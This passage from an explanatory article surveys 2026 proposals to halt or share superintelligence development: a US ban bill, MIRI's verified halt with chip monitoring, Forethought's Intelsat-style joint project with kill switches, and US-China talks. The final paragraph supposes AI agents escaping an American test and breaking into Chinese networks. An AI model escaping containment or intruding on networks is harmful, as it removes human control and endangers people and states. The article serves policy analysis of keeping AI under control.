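People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and organisations would face a "corporate death penalty". These penalties would deter a company much more than a government programme, because no court would dissolve the Defense Department and a president could pardon the officials involved. The sponsors say the ban covers every "person or entity", which sounds broad enough to include a state laboratory, but they would be wise to name federal agencies explicitly.

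The bill had not become law by December 2026. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it. A narrow ban would prohibit the method a programme would most likely use to get from AGI to superintelligence. Its drafters would have to decide how much AI help with research to allow, since OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of some research tasks without human help.

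A ban in one country could also let another take the lead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue such an agreement.

### An internationally verified halt

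MIRI believes it matters little which country builds a superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to control one. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States, China and other countries would stop frontier development together. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP.

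Inspectors would enforce the limit by watching the chips. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered sites. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if 16 of them trained a model at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, reaching the limit would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. A small laboratory could therefore keep its computers without posing much of a threat, provided it did not secretly link them to many others. Governments could also track new chips from the factory, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

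Better algorithms would undermine this limit. If they made training four times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would need only 10²⁴ about 3.3 years later. MIRI would therefore restrict some AI research as well. That is far harder to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't easily tell which researchers are working on a new algorithm. Such a restriction would also stop some useful science, and governments could abuse the surveillance needed to enforce it.

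MIRI's researchers point out that a single national project may be easier to stop than several companies. One government would already control all the work, and foreign inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But in most circumstances, merging the companies' work into one project also makes a halt less likely, because the government would have built the project to win and would have to admit inspectors from its main rival to its most secret buildings.

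Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2026 that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI. This is plausible even without a dramatic takeover. Nobody can recall the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Chips already sold are harder to find than chips still in the factory, and an army that relies on AI for its defences will be reluctant to turn it off. A government that plans to race first and negotiate later may no longer be able to enforce an agreement that it could have enforced in 2026.

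No major power had adopted the proposal by December 2026. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a design for an international project that would build AGI in place of rival national ones. The design is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 that created the first global network of communications satellites. In its central compromise, other countries would get a say in a few major decisions and the United States would control the daily work. This would make the United States more likely to accept the plan, and disagreements among members would be less likely to stall the project.

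The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* divides ownership, and with it most of the votes, as follows:

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
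| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, combined | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that follow the rules | 10% | Not specified separately |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. It would need two thirds of the vote for major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what rules the AI must follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. If every share had a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The votes of all eight other founders would be just enough, without support from anyone else.

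Shares owned by companies would weaken this check, because they carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly the two thirds it would need to make every major decision by itself. Forethought's outline of the plan also requires two thirds of the founding countries, or six of the nine, to agree. The draft treaty omits this condition, but a real treaty would need it.

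The project would limit racing mainly by holding a monopoly. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them and checked that the resulting AI could not do much to automate AI research. With no competitor in member countries, the project could slow down or pause for a few months at the most dangerous time. It would hire one or more companies to do the work and place half its computing power outside the United States.

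Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to its released models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return they would have to stay below the same training limit and not launch cyberattacks on members. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought hopes the benefits would give rivals less reason to race or steal the weights.

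Two further safeguards would make it hard for one country to seize the project. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and each founder's leaders could use kill switches in the data centres. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse to let eight other governments switch off its computers. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

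The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from such a project. Its allies also have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and could threaten to withhold those machines. Allies would be unlikely to make that threat over an ordinary commercial dispute, but they might if they thought an American AGI would leave them powerless.

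China is the difficult case because it could invest but would not be a founder and could not outvote the United States. The Chinese government might see the arrangement as an American national project with allied funding. There is a precedent in Intelsat itself, which the Soviet Union stayed out of before helping to found a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik was harmless, but a rival AGI project would bring back the race that the plan is meant to prevent.

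Forethought is tentative about all of this and does not plan to develop the work further. The note's author has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because AI progress might speed up less sharply than he had feared and ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment. He also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. A companion proposal is much more modest. Once AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties.

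### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

A verified halt would need far more agreement than the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, reached in 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Representative Ro Khanna urged Trump to seek a deal with him on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

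The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

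The reported promise is broader than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has publicly agreed to limit AI training, allow inspections of its data centres, or tell the other about a national project.

The incident channel may be the most useful result. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese networks, a quick message could persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident and not an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to sign their first agreements limiting strategic weapons.
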